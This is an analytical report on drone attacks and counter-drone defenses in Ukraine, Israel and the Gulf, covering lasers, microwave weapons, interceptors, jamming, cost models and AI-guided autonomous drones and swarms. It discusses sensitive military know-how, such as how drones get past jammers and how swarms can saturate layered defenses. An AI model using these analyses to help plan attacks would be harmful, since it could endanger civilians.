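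Early or smaller versions of Israel's Iron Beam laser shot down around 40 Hezbollah drones in the fall of 2024, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Israel to expand Iron Beam use as laser system*. The manufacturer, Rafael, released video of an interception in May 2025, according to *Ukrainian laser weapon achieves first confirmed kill against Russian jet-powered Geran* (Cazalet, 2026). The video is good evidence that the lasers worked in combat, but the total is the Israeli government's own count.

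The full-size Iron Beam has had a much slower start. The Defense Ministry announced in September 2025 that it was operational, and the air force received the first one on December 28. But on March 12, 2026, two weeks into the war with Iran, the military acknowledged that it was not using the laser regularly. On May 1 the air force said it needed 14 batteries to make a significant difference. These statements do not rule out occasional use, but they do not confirm that the laser has shot anything down.

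In August a senior defense official said that the military still had only one Iron Beam and that it was not operational (Zomer, 2026, *Iron Beam delivered to IDF, but ‘game-changing’ laser shield remains offline*). Earlier in the year, Rafael's chairman had expected the remaining work to take several days. The conflict with the 2025 announcement may be over the meaning of "operational", since the ministry's director-general based his claim of "full operational maturity" on interceptions in simulated scenarios.

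Israel had tested Iron Beam together with its Iron Dome missiles by mid-2026, with large groups of drones and missiles in mind, according to *Israel tests Iron Dome with Iron Beam* (Greenberg, 2026). In November, The Jerusalem Post's sources expected lasers to have a bigger role by the end of the year, though some thought Iron Beam would need several more years to overtake Iron Dome as the main short-range defense.

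### Ukraine and the United States

On November 25, 2026, Beskrestnov announced that a Ukrainian laser called Blysk had shot down a jet-powered Shahed near an important infrastructure site. Cazalet examined the footage and concluded that the drone was almost certainly a Geran-4. A representative of Carmine Sky, the manufacturer, said the laser has a range of up to 1 kilometer (Cook, 2026, *Laser shoots down Russian drone in world first, says Ukraine*).

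The kill is impressive at that range, because a drone flying at 550 km/h directly over the laser would be within reach for only about 13 seconds. In that time the laser could shoot down only one drone, or perhaps two. Ukraine had been using Blysk since the start of the month, and a single video doesn't show how many attempts failed.

The Tryzub, another Ukrainian laser, has been around longer but has less public evidence behind it. The commander of Ukraine's drone forces announced it in December 2024 and said two months later that laser technology was already hitting some targets. In November 2026 a Ukrainian unit began combat trials of a 3-kilowatt version against Shaheds and reconnaissance drones but disclosed no kills, according to h.ua's *Українські військові випробовують лазерний комплекс «Тризуб-3000» проти «Шахедів»* (2026).

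The developer says this version can damage a Shahed's thermal camera from up to 5 kilometers away but has to be closer to destroy the drone. That fits its low power, because a 3-kilowatt beam needs almost three minutes to deliver the energy that a 50-kilowatt beam delivers in ten seconds. Damaging the camera should help against a Shahed that an operator is steering by video, but a Shahed following satellite navigation can fly without the camera.

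Shrivastav reports in *US Laser Weapons Deployed In Strait Of Hormuz* that American forces have deployed lasers in the strait. The US military has acknowledged using lasers to intercept drones in the Middle East. Cazalet considers American, Russian and Turkish claims of laser kills unverified because no footage accompanied them.

A US military laser shot down three Mexican cartel drones in southern Texas in August 2026 (Stone, 2026, *US military uses laser to down 3 Mexican cartel drones near border*). In two earlier incidents in Texas, crews misidentified their targets, a mistake that a stronger beam would not have prevented. *The Pentagon is testing lasers and microwaves to stop drone swarms* (Scoles) describes how US border officers fired a laser called LOCUST in February at what may have been a party balloon. They had not coordinated with the aviation authorities, who closed the airspace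 around El Paso's airport. Two weeks later, the military used a laser to shoot down a drone that belonged to the border agency.

### What the tests involved

The table lists the main tests. Besides the Royal Navy and Scoles, its sources are the British government announcement *Boost for Armed Forces as new laser weapon takes down high-speed drones* (Defence Equipment & Support), Ruitenberg's *In first, British Army uses radio-wave weapon to knock out drone swarm* (2025), a press release from Epirus (2025), and Morales's *Defense firm's EMP 'Dragon' weapon fries 51 jam-proof drones simultaneously* (2026).

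| Weapon and date | Targets | Result | Range | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DragonFire laser, reported January 2024 | Drones over a Hebrides test range | First drones destroyed | Classified | Royal Navy |
| British radio-wave weapon, reported April 2025 | Several drones | Hit at the same time | No figure | Ruitenberg |
| Leonidas, August 2025 | 61 small quadcopters | 61 disabled, 49 of them with one pulse | No figure | Epirus |
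| DragonFire, reported November 2025 | Drones that can fly at up to 650 km/h | Shot down | Classified | Defence Equipment & Support |
| US Army prototype based on Leonidas, June 2026 | 12 drones | All 12 fell | No figure | Scoles |
| LOCUST laser, June 2026 | One drone | Defeated | No figure | Scoles |
| Ejderha (Aselsan, Turkey), reported November 2026 | 51 drones, including fiber-optic models | All 51 at once, according to the maker | No figure | Morales |

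Epirus ran the 2025 Leonidas test at Camp Atterbury in Indiana in front of an invited audience. New Atlas describes several stages. Two groups of three drones approached without warning from opposite directions, and Leonidas disabled both. An audience member then chose which of two drones Leonidas should hit first. In another stage, it brought down a single drone in a safe zone. The test ended with the group of 49.

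Letting a spectator pick the target makes a staged result less likely. Unmanned Airspace's *Epirus’ Leonidas defeats 49-drone swarm with one electromagnetic burst* reports that observers from the US military and foreign countries also attended, although Axios said it was the only news outlet invited. The June 2026 demonstration adds some support because the Army's own prototype worked against all 12 drones in front of the US defense secretary.

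The main doubt is whether these results would carry over to Shaheds. The 49 drones were similar to commercial quadcopters, according to Overt Defense's *Epirus Leonidas System Disables 49-Drone Swarm in Successful Test* (2025). A quadcopter falls as soon as its motor controls fail, while a Shahed has wings and a piston or jet engine, and its electronics may respond differently. Distance matters as much as the number of drones, because disabling 49 at 2 kilometers would protect a power station but disabling them at 200 meters might not. A single pulse also reaches only the drones inside the cone, so a raid arriving from several directions over an hour would not present 49 targets at once.

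DragonFire's 2025 test used more relevant targets, drones that can reach 650 km/h, which is faster than the jet-powered Shaheds Russia flew in large numbers in 2026. But the announcement gives the speed the drones can reach, and they may have been flying slower when the laser hit them. The government also says the laser can hit a £1 coin from a kilometer away. This is evidence of accurate aim, but it doesn't show how well the laser would cope with ten drones in a row, or with a wet night in the North Atlantic.

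### Cheap shots, expensive weapons

A DragonFire shot costs no more than £10, and an Iron Beam shot is supposed to cost a few shekels. Both are far less than the $8,300 to $12,500 that Ukraine appears to spend on interceptor drones for each Shahed they destroy, if Syrskyi's success rate is right.

The weapons themselves are expensive. Epirus received a $43.6 million Army contract in 2025 that includes two second-generation microwave systems, so each costs at most about $22 million. If destroying a drone with interceptors costs $12,500, such a system would have to stop about 1,700 drones to pay for itself. It might eventually do that beside a Kyiv power station, but never at a quiet base. Britain is paying £316 million for its first DragonFires, according to The Aviationist's *DragonFire Laser Weapon Engages High Speed Drones in Latest Test* (2025). The same money would buy well over 100,000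 interceptor drones at $3,000 each, more than Ukraine built in 2025.

Short range also makes large areas expensive to cover. A weapon that reaches 1 kilometer in every direction covers about 3 square kilometers, so covering Kyiv's 840 square kilometers would take about 270 Blysks, even without overlap. With a range of 3 kilometers, the number falls to about 30. Iron Beam is supposed to reach about 10 kilometers. If each of the air force's 14 batteries covered a circle of that radius, together they would cover about a fifth of Israel.

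Stopping a concentrated raid takes several lasers covering the same area. By the calculation above, stopping 50 jet-powered drones that arrive together would take 17 lasers, all within range of the group. Lasers therefore make the most sense around a few valuable sites and on ships, which carry their defenses with them.

### Little effect on the wars so far

Lasers have destroyed too few drones to change any recent campaign. In 2026, Ukraine's video system recorded about 3,600 hits a month on Shahed-type drones by all weapons. Even if lasers had destroyed 40 drones every month, which is Israel's total so far, they would have accounted for only about 1 percent of those hits. Israel fought most of its 2026 war with Iran without regular help from its Iron Beam laser.

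More lasers would do little for Ukraine on cloudy nights, when its interceptor drones also struggle. Microwave weapons would complement the interceptors better, if they can be shown to work against Shaheds at a useful distance.

The United States plans to have many more of these weapons by the end of the decade. In March 2026, during Iran's drone attacks, the Pentagon was aiming to field lasers at scale within 36 months (Keller, 2026, *The Pentagon wants to field laser weapons at scale within 3 years*). The Army has since committed to a joint laser program by 2028 (Lawrence, 2026, *After Army commits to Joint Laser Weapon System program by 2028*). In October, the Pentagon named four laser and microwave weapons to field and test at US bases (Scanlon, 2026, *Pentagon names 4 directed-energy weapons for counter-drone program at US bases*).

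Slow progress so far gives some reason to doubt these dates. Epirus delivered its first microwave prototype to the Army by November 2023 (Judson (2023), in *Army gets first high-power microwave prototype to counter drone swarms*), and the Army was still demonstrating a prototype in June 2026. Philip Perconti, a former chief scientist of the Army who now works for a company that mounts LOCUST on armored vehicles, told Scoles that powerful lasers with delicate optics are hard to build. Engineers then have to make them tough enough to ride on a vehicle without disturbing the optics or the power supply.

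## How the cases compare in results, cost and speed of adaptation

Attackers have found at least a partial answer to every defense described so far except lasers and microwave weapons, which are still so rare that attackers have had little reason to adapt to them. They have usually done this by changing the drone and sometimes by choosing a different target. The table lists the nine cases. Most of the figures originated with the Ukrainian, Emirati or Israeli government, and each row measures something different, so percentages from different rows are not comparable. In the last column, A is the time the attacker took to weaken the defense, and D is the time the defender took to recover or respond.

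| Attack | Main defense | Best result | Worst result | Cost per kill | Attacker's counter | Months to answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Propeller-driven Shaheds, Ukraine | All layers together | 97% stopped (Feb. 2025) | 81% stopped (Oct. 2025) | No overall figure | New antennas and routes, then jets | A: 2; D: 11 |
| Low or quiet drones | Radar and microphones | 80 of 84 shot down in one night (2024) | Tower 22: four minutes' notice, no reaction | $400–1,000 per microphone station | Higher routes, altered sound | No dates |
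| Shaheds within reach of short-range crews | Guns and interceptor drones | Interceptors made over 70% of kills near Kyiv (Feb. 2026) | 24% of interceptor sorties succeeded | $8,300–12,500 (interceptors) | Altitude against guns, speed against interceptors | A: about 5; D: about 12 |
| Satellite-guided drones, Ukraine | Jamming and spoofing | 45% lost in one night (Dec. 2024) | Older jammers ineffective (early 2025) | €1,130–4,500 | Antennas with more elements | A: 1–3; D: 3 |
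| Jet-powered Shaheds | F-16s, missiles, interceptors | 84% stopped in one daytime attack (Sept. 30, 2026) | 55% stopped (Sept. 2026) | $20,000–450,000 in F-16 ammunition | More launches, faster models | D: 3–5 |
| FPV drones at the front | Jamming | 31% of one team's flights brought down | No effect on fiber-optic drones | No figure | Fiber-optic cable | D: over 30, still incomplete |
| Drones near roads and air bases | Nets, cages, shelters | No measured result | About 12 aircraft destroyed in the open (June 2025) | Nets from $40,000 per km | Holes in nets, unprotected targets | D: over 12 for bomber shelters |
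| Shaheds, Gulf states | Aircraft, guns, missiles | 96% stopped (UAE, March 4–8, 2026) | 14 of 26 projectiles hit ships | $25,000–6 million per shot | Attacks on radars and ships | D: about 10 days to save missiles |
| Various drones | Lasers and microwaves | 61 of 61 in a test; about 40 combat kills | Iron Beam not in regular use (March 2026) | £10 or less per laser shot | None reported | Too few in use |

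The costs cover ammunition or equipment, not crews, and the laser figure leaves out the weapon itself.

### No defense kept its best result

CNAS (February 2024) rated electronic warfare the most effective way to stop drones. CSIS reports that Ukraine's monthly interception rate for Shaheds then rose from 77 percent in February to 97 percent in May, which seemed to support this rating. What appears to be a Russian technical report blamed the losses on a flawed antenna, which seems to have been two four-element units placed side by side. CSIS is not sure that Shaheds ever carried this antenna, but by January 2025 they were flying with one that had eight elements arranged in a circle.

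When Ukraine's jamming weakened in spring 2025, the national interception rate fell by only 13 percentage points, because guns, missiles and aircraft could still shoot at drones that stayed on course. This is some of the better evidence for using several layers. One layer can also make another more effective. According to ABC News, Ukrainian crews use electronic warfare and AI to steer drones into narrow corridors, where interceptors are more likely to catch them. But layers often share a weakness. Cloud hampers both interceptor drones and lasers, and *Ukraine improves drone interception rates despite Starlink disruptions* (Euronews, October 2026) reported that trouble with the satellite network threatened Ukraine's progress against jets.

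Price has mattered more than accuracy. A million dollars buys 400 Sting interceptors at $2,500 each, which would destroy 96 drones if only 24 percent of sorties succeeded. The same money buys two short-range air defense missiles at $450,000 each, which can destroy two drones at most. But the cheap interceptor is a better buy only if it can reach the drone. *Ukraine spent three years learning to catch Russian drones* (Vivdych, 2026) argues that jet-powered Shaheds threaten the cheap layer that keeps Ukraine's whole defense affordable, though they do not defeat its missile defense.

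Production has often decided how long a defense could last. The Gulf states fired Patriots far faster than the manufacturer could replace them, while Ukrainian units were receiving more interceptor drones in a day than the manufacturer's annual output of its newest Patriots. Production mattered just as much to the attacker. A jet-powered Shahed first appeared over Ukraine in January 2024, according to CSIS, but jet-powered Shaheds became a serious problem only when Russia could launch thousands a month.

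### Distance, speed and area

In the clearest comparison of slow and fast drones, from the week of November 22 to 28, 2026, the same defenders in the same weather stopped 91 percent of drones without jet engines and 77 percent of jet-powered drones. Fenbert reports that Drapatyi has since said Ukraine stops 95 to 100 percent of ordinary Shaheds, depending on the weather. Short-range weapons lose the most effectiveness against faster drones. Katola (2026) reports in *Ukraine's new interceptor drone moves toward mass production after first kills* that faster drones can cut a mobile fire group's reaction time from about a minute to as little as six seconds.

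Cities get more warning of a drone attack than soldiers at the front. A Shahed bound for Kyiv may pass many crews over several hundred kilometers, and each has a chance to shoot it down. Israeli soldiers in Lebanon often had only three or four seconds, so nets and shotguns were more useful to them than a better interceptor would have been. The UAE had less distance than Ukraine in which to shoot drones down and lacked Ukraine's cheap interceptors, but it faced far fewer drones and could afford to use aircraft and expensive missiles.

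Large areas favor the attacker because most counter-drone weapons have a short range. The Strategist attributes Ukraine's success against Russian oil refineries to Russia's vast territory and overstretched air defenses. Ships in the Gulf were similarly hard to defend because they were spread over a wide area and few had an air-defense battery nearby.

Zagorodnyuk (2026), in *The New Revolution in Military Affairs*, argues that an air force can control the sky at high altitude and still be unable to stop drones flying a few hundred meters up. Iran's campaign supports this, since its drones kept reaching the Gulf even though American and Israeli aircraft were bombing Iran throughout.

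### Why some answers take weeks and others years

Published estimates of the adaptation cycle are much shorter than most of the intervals in the table. Analysts cited by CEPA put it at a few weeks. Air Commodore Blythe Crawford of Britain's Royal Air Force told a conference that equipment needs an upgrade about every eight weeks, according to Breaking Defense. Davis (2025), in *Drones and the Changing Character of War*, says the two sides often respond to each other's innovations in less than 12 weeks. Defense.info's *Russian Learning from Ukrainian Drone Warfare* (2025) found that Russian changes followed Ukrainian ones by three to six months.

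These estimates apply to new software, radio frequencies and antennas. New devices and aircraft have usually taken longer to come into wide use, as the next table shows. The table's first three rows draw mainly on CSIS.

| Change | First seen | In wide use | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mobile-network modems on Shaheds | November 2023 | June 2025 | 19 months |
| Mesh radios on Shaheds | Summer 2025 | Early 2026 | 6–8 months |
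| Jet engines on Shaheds | January 2024 | July 2026 | 30 months |
| Ukrainian interceptor drones | Summer 2024 | Early 2026 | about 18 months |

The jet engine took longest because it required a new aircraft. Russia first put one in the old Shahed airframe, which was too weak for the forces at jet speeds, so it had to redesign the airframe and change its production lines. Ukraine therefore had two and a half years between seeing its first jet-powered Shahed and facing large numbers of them.

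An attacker may struggle to learn what went wrong with a one-way drone, because it does not come back. The first modem on a Shahed, taped to its tail in a 3D-printed box, probably helped. Ukrainian analysts thought that if its signal stopped, Russian operators could infer that air defenses were nearby and route later drones around them. Defenders, by contrast, can examine the wreckage. Ukrainian soldiers also message the factories directly, according to The Cipher Brief, so designers hear about problems almost immediately.

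Design has rarely been the longest step. Lima's engineers needed three months for their new jammer. Ukrainian member of parliament Serhiy Rakhmanin said in September 2026 that an interceptor fast enough for jets could be built, but that the major hurdle was producing it cheaply in large numbers (NV, *Mass-producing affordable drone interceptors is Ukraine's next major hurdle*, 2026).

Testing caused more trouble because the companies had few real targets in the winter of 2025–26. Russia did not launch jet-powered Shaheds in large numbers until the summer. Eight Ukrainian companies said their interceptors were ready that winter, but combat showed that speed alone was not enough to catch the jets (Mukhina, 2026, *Combat shows speed alone can't catch Russia's jet-powered drones*).

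Procurement can waste months after a design works, as it did with the Octopus interceptor. In countries at peace, a system may be out of date by the time a ministry signs the contract, according to Euronews (2026), which also quotes a warning that drones bought now could be obsolete in 12 months. Buying small batches and paying to keep factories ready would reduce this risk. But the Gulf states needed their interceptors on the first day of the war, so countries still need some stockpile.

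Makers of the new interceptors said they might need six months, which would go to scaling up factories and training pilots. In September a Ukrainian military spokesperson credited Russia with knowing how to scale (Mukhina 2026, *Credit to the Russians, they know how to scale*). Zagorodnyuk contrasts Russia's centralized system with Ukraine's hundreds of firms and volunteer groups. According to The Cipher Brief, Ukraine's many parallel projects produce quick improvements that are hard to spread. The contrast is real but easy to overstate, because Russia's two main Shahed factories often solved the same problem in different ways, and Ukraine made 40,000 interceptors in a single month once it had working designs.

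About 1,250 fewer jets would have got through in September and October 2026 if Ukraine had adapted sooner and stopped 80 percent of them, as it was doing by December.

### Do drones favor the attacker?

In *Will the Drone Always Get Through?* (2022), Calcara, Gilli and colleagues challenge the common assumption that drones make attacking easier. They studied only armed drones weighing more than 600 kilograms, such as the American Reaper, whereas a Shahed-136 weighs about 200. They argue that being small and flying low and slowly protects the drones they studied less than people assume. A Reaper has a longer wingspan than an F-16, and radars mounted higher up with better filters can detect low, slow aircraft.

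They are more cautious about saturation and grant that mass might well give the attacker an advantage, but they point out that defenders can use mass too. They expect jamming, microwaves and eventually lasers to help, and imagine an "aerial minefield" of autonomous defenders that fly into incoming drones. They also think cheap drones will have to trade range against payload, so strengthening a few critical sites might be enough. *Why drones have not revolutionized war* (2022), a companion article by the same four scholars and Raffaele Marchetti, examines wars in Libya, Syria and Nagorno-Karabakh and concludes that drones alone did not have revolutionary effects.

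Davis, a US Army colonel, thinks the real change is that cheap drones can now find and destroy any large concentration of troops, while an army still needs to concentrate troops to take or hold ground. He considers this more important than whether attack or defense has the advantage, and uses two models of combat to explain it.

Lanchester's law, from the First World War, describes continuous aimed fire. If A and B are the numbers on each side, and a and b are the rates at which each fighter destroys enemies, the two sides are equally strong when

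a × A² = b × B²

Concentrating forces helps in two ways, because a larger force does more damage and has more fighters left to carry on. If 200 fighters meet 100 equally good ones and fight to the end, the larger side has about 173 survivors (the square root of 200² − 100²).

Wayne Hughes, a naval officer, developed a different model for missiles that arrive in salvos. In its simplest form,

units lost = (accurate shots − shots stopped) / hits needed to destroy one unit

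Suppose a defense can stop 450 drones and each drone that gets through destroys one truck. A salvo of 500 drones destroys 50 trucks and a salvo of 600 destroys 150, so a fifth more drones do three times the damage. A weaker side that fires first can destroy a concentrated force before that force can shoot back. Davis concludes that troops should stay dispersed, gather briefly to attack, and disperse again.

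Ukraine's losses on its supply road in Kursk and Russia's use of tiny infantry groups at the front both suggest that Davis is right. Zagorodnyuk says that drone units make up 20 percent of Ukraine's forces but cause over 80 percent of enemy casualties, though this is a Ukrainian estimate. Davis also calculates that one Javelin anti-tank missile costs as much as 130 FPV drones, which would score 13 hits even if only one in ten succeeded. Jajcay's team had a higher success rate than that, though a single FPV hit often does not destroy a tank.

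Davis's cost comparison for the Red Sea is much weaker. He compares SM-3 interceptors, which cost more than $15 million each, with Houthi drones that cost $2,000 to $20,000. But the SM-3 is designed to hit ballistic missiles above the atmosphere and cannot shoot down a low-flying drone.

The long-range raids on Ukraine fit Hughes's equation but give less support to the idea that large numbers of cheap drones were decisive. Ukraine's results on the record day in May 2026 suggest that Russia's ordinary raids were far smaller than what Ukraine could stop nationwide. In the week of November 22 to 28, Russia launched only about 13 percent more drones a day than in May, yet more than twice as many got through. Jet engines on the drones had reduced the number Ukraine could stop, which hurt its defense far more than the extra launches did.

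Calcara and colleagues were right about large drones. Lawfare quotes a Ukrainian pilot who said Russia's air defenses would have a 90 percent chance of shooting down the Gray Eagle, an American drone similar to the Reaper. Calcara and colleagues' aerial minefield also resembles the interceptor drones Ukraine now uses, although pilots still steer most of those. But lasers and microwaves have contributed very little so far, and some Russian Shaheds now carry 100-kilogram warheads and can still reach targets deep inside Ukraine.

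They also distinguish changes that make an attack easier from changes that make it easy. They note that cutting a radar's detection range from 300 to 200 kilometers leaves the defender enough time to respond, but cutting it from 130 to 30 might not. Similarly, a jet-powered Shahed's extra speed makes it only slightly harder for an F-16 to catch than a propeller-driven one, but leaves most machine-gun crews almost no chance of shooting it down.

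Their test is whether drones can get through, and they deliberately exclude the cost of stopping them. By that standard, the UAE's defense succeeded. It looks much less successful once you count the Patriot missiles it used, which by one estimate were about three-quarters of the country's stock in the first month. Kallenborn, in *Swords and Shields*, expects autonomous weapons to be cheaper for the defender than for the attacker, partly because the defender's may not need to move. Ukraine's interceptors have to fly fast and far, but still cost a small fraction of what a Shahed does.

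One side of the debate can cite May 2026 as evidence for the defense, and the other can cite October 2025 and September 2026 as evidence for the attacker.

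## What AI already does in attack drones and drone defenses

By late 2026, software could follow a target, navigate without satellites, coordinate small groups of drones and help officers choose what to strike. Some of these abilities are far more developed than others. Both armies in Ukraine use drones that steer themselves over the last stretch to the target, but neither has flown a raid in which hundreds of drones react to one another.

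### How a drone finishes an attack without its pilot

In the simplest terminal guidance, the pilot marks a target in the camera picture. The software looks for the same pattern in each frame and steers the drone to keep it centered. This happens on board, so the drone continues if it loses its radio link. The software doesn't have to identify the target. In a demonstration in Maryland, an operator marked five patches on the image of an old British tank. Five small drones running software from the company Auterion then flew the last 200 meters on their own and hit the tank's side with chalk charges, according to a Bloomberg article carried by InternetUA (2026).

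More advanced software recognizes kinds of objects. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* reports that the recognition range has grown from 300 meters to an average of 1 kilometer in combat, and up to 2 kilometers in ideal conditions. The longer range makes a truck's jammer much less useful. In the earlier example, the jammer cut the pilot's link when the drone was 300 meters from the truck. A drone that locks on at 1 kilometer no longer needs the link by then. To cut the link at 1 kilometer, the jammer would need about 11 times as much power.

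CSIS puts the success rate at 10 to 20 percent without autonomous navigation and 70 to 80 percent with it. Kateryna Bondar, who wrote the study, is a former adviser to the Ukrainian government, according to Breaking Defense. The higher figure may not always mean a direct hit, because Ukrainian forces sometimes expect only a hit within a "reasonable radius" of the target. The improvement also depends on the pilots' earlier success rate. For Jajcay's team, preventing every loss to jamming would have raised the rate from 43 percent to about 65, a much smaller gain than CSIS estimates. The American company Shield AI, which sells autonomy software, claims at least 75 percent for munitions using it in real conflicts (Aviation Week's *Autonomy Software Key To Restoring Precision To Munitions*).

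The technology can be inexpensive. *Price of record-breaking Ukraine AI FPV drone slashed to $500* (Amir, 2026) describes a Ukrainian FPV drone with terminal guidance that reportedly hit a target 110 kilometers away. At $500 a flight, a hit costs about $3,300 if 15 percent of flights succeed and about $670 if 75 percent do.

### Drones that choose their own targets

Ukrainian military intelligence says Russia's V2U, a small propeller-driven attack drone, can search for and select targets by itself. It first appeared in combat in February 2025, and by mid-May Russia was using as many as 30 to 50 a day, according to Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia's new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025). It searches up to 60 kilometers behind the front for objects that match stored pictures of tanks, artillery and air defenses (Euromaidan Press' *Russia's new V2U AI drone hunts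 Ukraine's best weapons*).

In 2026 Russia put similar software on the Molniya, a drone it builds in much larger numbers. On July 6 a Molniya killed three people at a gas station in Zaporizhzhia, according to DroneXL's *Nvidia Chip Guided the Russian AI Drone That Killed Three Ukrainians* (2026), which summarizes reporting by The New York Times. Operators had sent it toward the gas station, where its software probably picked out the propane tanks. But the drone failed to get around an apartment building, hit a wall and exploded near people who were sheltering.

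The evidence that this drone chose its target is unusually good. The wreckage had no radio antenna, and Russia had not encrypted the computer, so investigators could read the code that listed what to attack. In other cases, the only evidence is a computer module. Militarnyi's *NVIDIA Modules Used in Multiple Types of Russian AI-Powered Drones and Missiles* (2026) reports the same American-designed module in several Russian weapons. When Ukraine's intelligence service found one in a cruise missile, it said only that this "may indicate" the use of AI (Defence Intelligence of Ukraine's *War&Sanctions* (2026)).

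Ukraine has comparable drones. The Saker Scout can identify 64 categories of military equipment and keep attacking after losing its link, according to Vision of Humanity. The Bumblebee, made by Swift Beat, a company owned by former Google chief Eric Schmidt, can pick out a particular target at a base and hit it with or without a pilot, according to LB.ua. Such drones were rare until recently. In 2024, Ukraine bought 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, about half a percent of the roughly two million drones it produced (The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots*).

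### What confuses the software

Choosing a target is harder than following one. In May 2025, seven V2U drones attacked vehicles beside a parcel office in a village in the Kharkiv region, with a market nearby. Long War Journal notes that the software may have mistaken civilian vehicles for military ones, or Russia may have programmed it to attack civilian vehicles because soldiers on both sides drive them.

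Darkness and fog limit the drone's cameras, and trees, buildings and wreckage can hide a vehicle or look like one. CSIS says the software can recognize some decoys and camouflage that fool people, but needs constant retraining as the enemy changes its methods.

The Molfar Intelligence Institute (2026), a Ukrainian research group, argues that large numbers of drones would make up for an error rate of 25 percent. If the errors are independent, the attacker needs only a third more drones to get the same number of hits. But drones with the same software tend to make the same mistakes. A decoy that fools one may fool all of them until the developers retrain the software, much as one good antenna design let every Shahed resist the same jammer. The attacker also has to accept that some of the errors will kill civilians.

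### Finding the way by camera

A drone that compares the ground below with stored images can work out its position without satellites. American Tomahawk cruise missiles used this method in the 1980s. Molfar reports that the unit in a Russian Kh-101 cruise missile weighs about 20 kilograms, whereas a computer the size of a credit card can now do the job. It says the Geran-4, Geran-5 and Molniya carry such a system. The V2U also has a laser rangefinder, which may let it match the rise and fall of the ground against a map.

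Without satellite navigation, a drone drifts about 2 kilometers for every 100 it flies. If it corrects its position by recognizing the ground every 10 kilometers, the error never grows much beyond 200 meters. Software can recognize a target from 1 kilometer away, so this is accurate enough to bring the drone within range. Even large numbers of Ukraine's Lima jammers would do little to such a drone.

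Cloud hinders the defenders, but it also hinders camera navigation, because a drone flying above it can't see the ground. The drone then has to rely on satellite or inertial navigation, or fly below the cloud, where guns can reach it. Snow and plowing can also cause problems by making the ground look different from the stored images.

### Large salvos and small swarms

Militarnyi's *Drone Swarms* (2026) defines a swarm as autonomous drones that carry out a common mission with limited human control, for example by redistributing targets after losses. Drones that arrive together because someone planned their routes are a salvo. People often call any large drone raid a swarm, but neither the record raid of 1,428 drones in May 2026 nor Operation Spider's Web, which used 117 drones, meets Militarnyi's definition. Militarnyi found no public evidence that Shaheds redistribute their targets in flight.

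Swarms used in combat have been much smaller. According to The Cipher Brief, the Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that Ukrainian units had used software from the company Swarmer more than 100 times, with three to eight drones at a time. Militarnyi also mentions groups of up to 25, and writes that an operator sets the mission and area, and the drones can then divide scouting and attack among themselves.

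Fink and Westlake (2026) give a far larger figure in *NATO Drones*, reporting that Swarmer's software has supported 100,000 combat missions since April 2024. They help develop such systems, and their figure includes all missions, not only those in which drones worked as a group. They say the operator still confirms each target.

The table lists the largest documented groups and some smaller ones whose tasks are known. The last two rows are secondhand reports with little detail.

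| Use or test | Drones | Operators | What the drones did themselves | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swarmer, combat, by 2025 | 3–8 | No figure | Divided scouting and attack | The Cipher Brief, Militarnyi |
| V2U group, combat, May 2025 | 7 | No figure | Flew in a circle, then dived at targets | Long War Journal |
| Auterion, test, reported August 2026 | 5 | 1 | Followed marked points for 200 meters | InternetUA |
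| American test (DARPA) | 110 | 1 | No detail | Small Wars Journal |
| Chinese demonstration | about 200 | 1 | No detail | Small Wars Journal |

Small Wars Journal's *Humanity's Last Order* (2026) reports that the American operator could control the drones 97 percent of the time. This figure seems to measure how often one person could handle the workload, not how many drones would survive or hit something in battle. Nobody was shooting at these drones or trying hard to cut their links. Samuel Bendett, an adviser at the research organization CNA, told The Cipher Brief that the components of a swarm existed but had not yet been combined, and that the hard part was adapting to a changing battlefield.

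Partial coordination is already useful. Ukrainian troops use software that plans routes for a group of cargo drones and flies them without GPS. One operator switches between the drones and takes over for the final minutes. One battalion doubled its deliveries within a month, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Multi-drone control* (2026).

### How much coordination would add

A simple calculation shows roughly what a true swarm could gain against a layered defense. Suppose drones attack ten equally valuable targets, and each drone that gets through destroys one. Each of the defense's two layers stops half of the drones that reach it, so a quarter get through. The table gives the average number of targets destroyed.

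| Drones launched | Each picks a target at random | Equal numbers sent to each target | Perfect reassignment after losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4.0 | 4.4 | 5.0 |
| 40 | 6.4 | 6.8 | 8.9 |
| 80 | 8.7 | 9.0 | 10.0 |

With 40 drones and fixed targets, four drones fly toward each target. All four fail with probability 0.75⁴, or 0.32, so the raid destroys 6.8 targets on average. Some targets are hit two or three times while others are missed. A perfect swarm would avoid this waste and destroy 8.9, about as many as 80 drones with fixed targets. Drones that choose their own targets without communicating do slightly worse than drones following an ordinary plan.

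The last column overstates how many targets the swarm would destroy, because the inner layer may shoot down a drone seconds before impact, when no other drone has time to replace it. If the drones can reassign targets only after the outer layer, 40 of them destroy about 7.3 targets, not many more than under the fixed plan. The calculation also leaves out that a swarm might find a gap in the defense and send more drones through it, which could matter more than reassigning targets. Stacie Pettyjohn of CNAS described such a tactic to The Cipher Brief, in which some drones draw the defenders' fire so that others can get past.

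Coordination helps defenders for the same reason. In the model at the start, 200 interceptors let through 9 of 100 drones when they are spread evenly across the targets, and about 25 when each interceptor picks its target at random. Without coordination, the defense would need about 343 interceptors to let through only 9. Software that assigns targets perfectly would therefore save about 143 interceptors, or about $430,000 at $3,000 each. The software needs a shared and accurate radar picture, which many Ukrainian crews lack.

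### Turrets, interceptors and automatic fire

Air defense was one of the first parts of war that armed forces automated. Paul Scharre of CNAS told Luisa Rodriguez in an October 2025 interview that warships have had automatic modes since at least the 1980s, for attacks too fast for people to handle. Crews have rarely used those modes in combat. He also said that Patriot systems shot down friendly aircraft in 2003. Fully automatic fire would be risky over Ukraine's cities because it could hit the Ukrainian fighters, helicopters and interceptors flying there.

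An automatic turret mainly helps with aiming. If a bullet averages 700 meters a second, it takes 1.4 seconds to travel 1 kilometer. In that time a propeller-driven Shahed moves about 70 meters and a jet-powered one at 600 km/h about 240, so the gun has to aim that far ahead. A computer that is tracking the drone well can calculate that distance much better than a gunner. But the turret has the same short range as any other gun. Ukraine credited turrets with only 26 kills in June 2026 and has published no total since it put hundreds of them into service.

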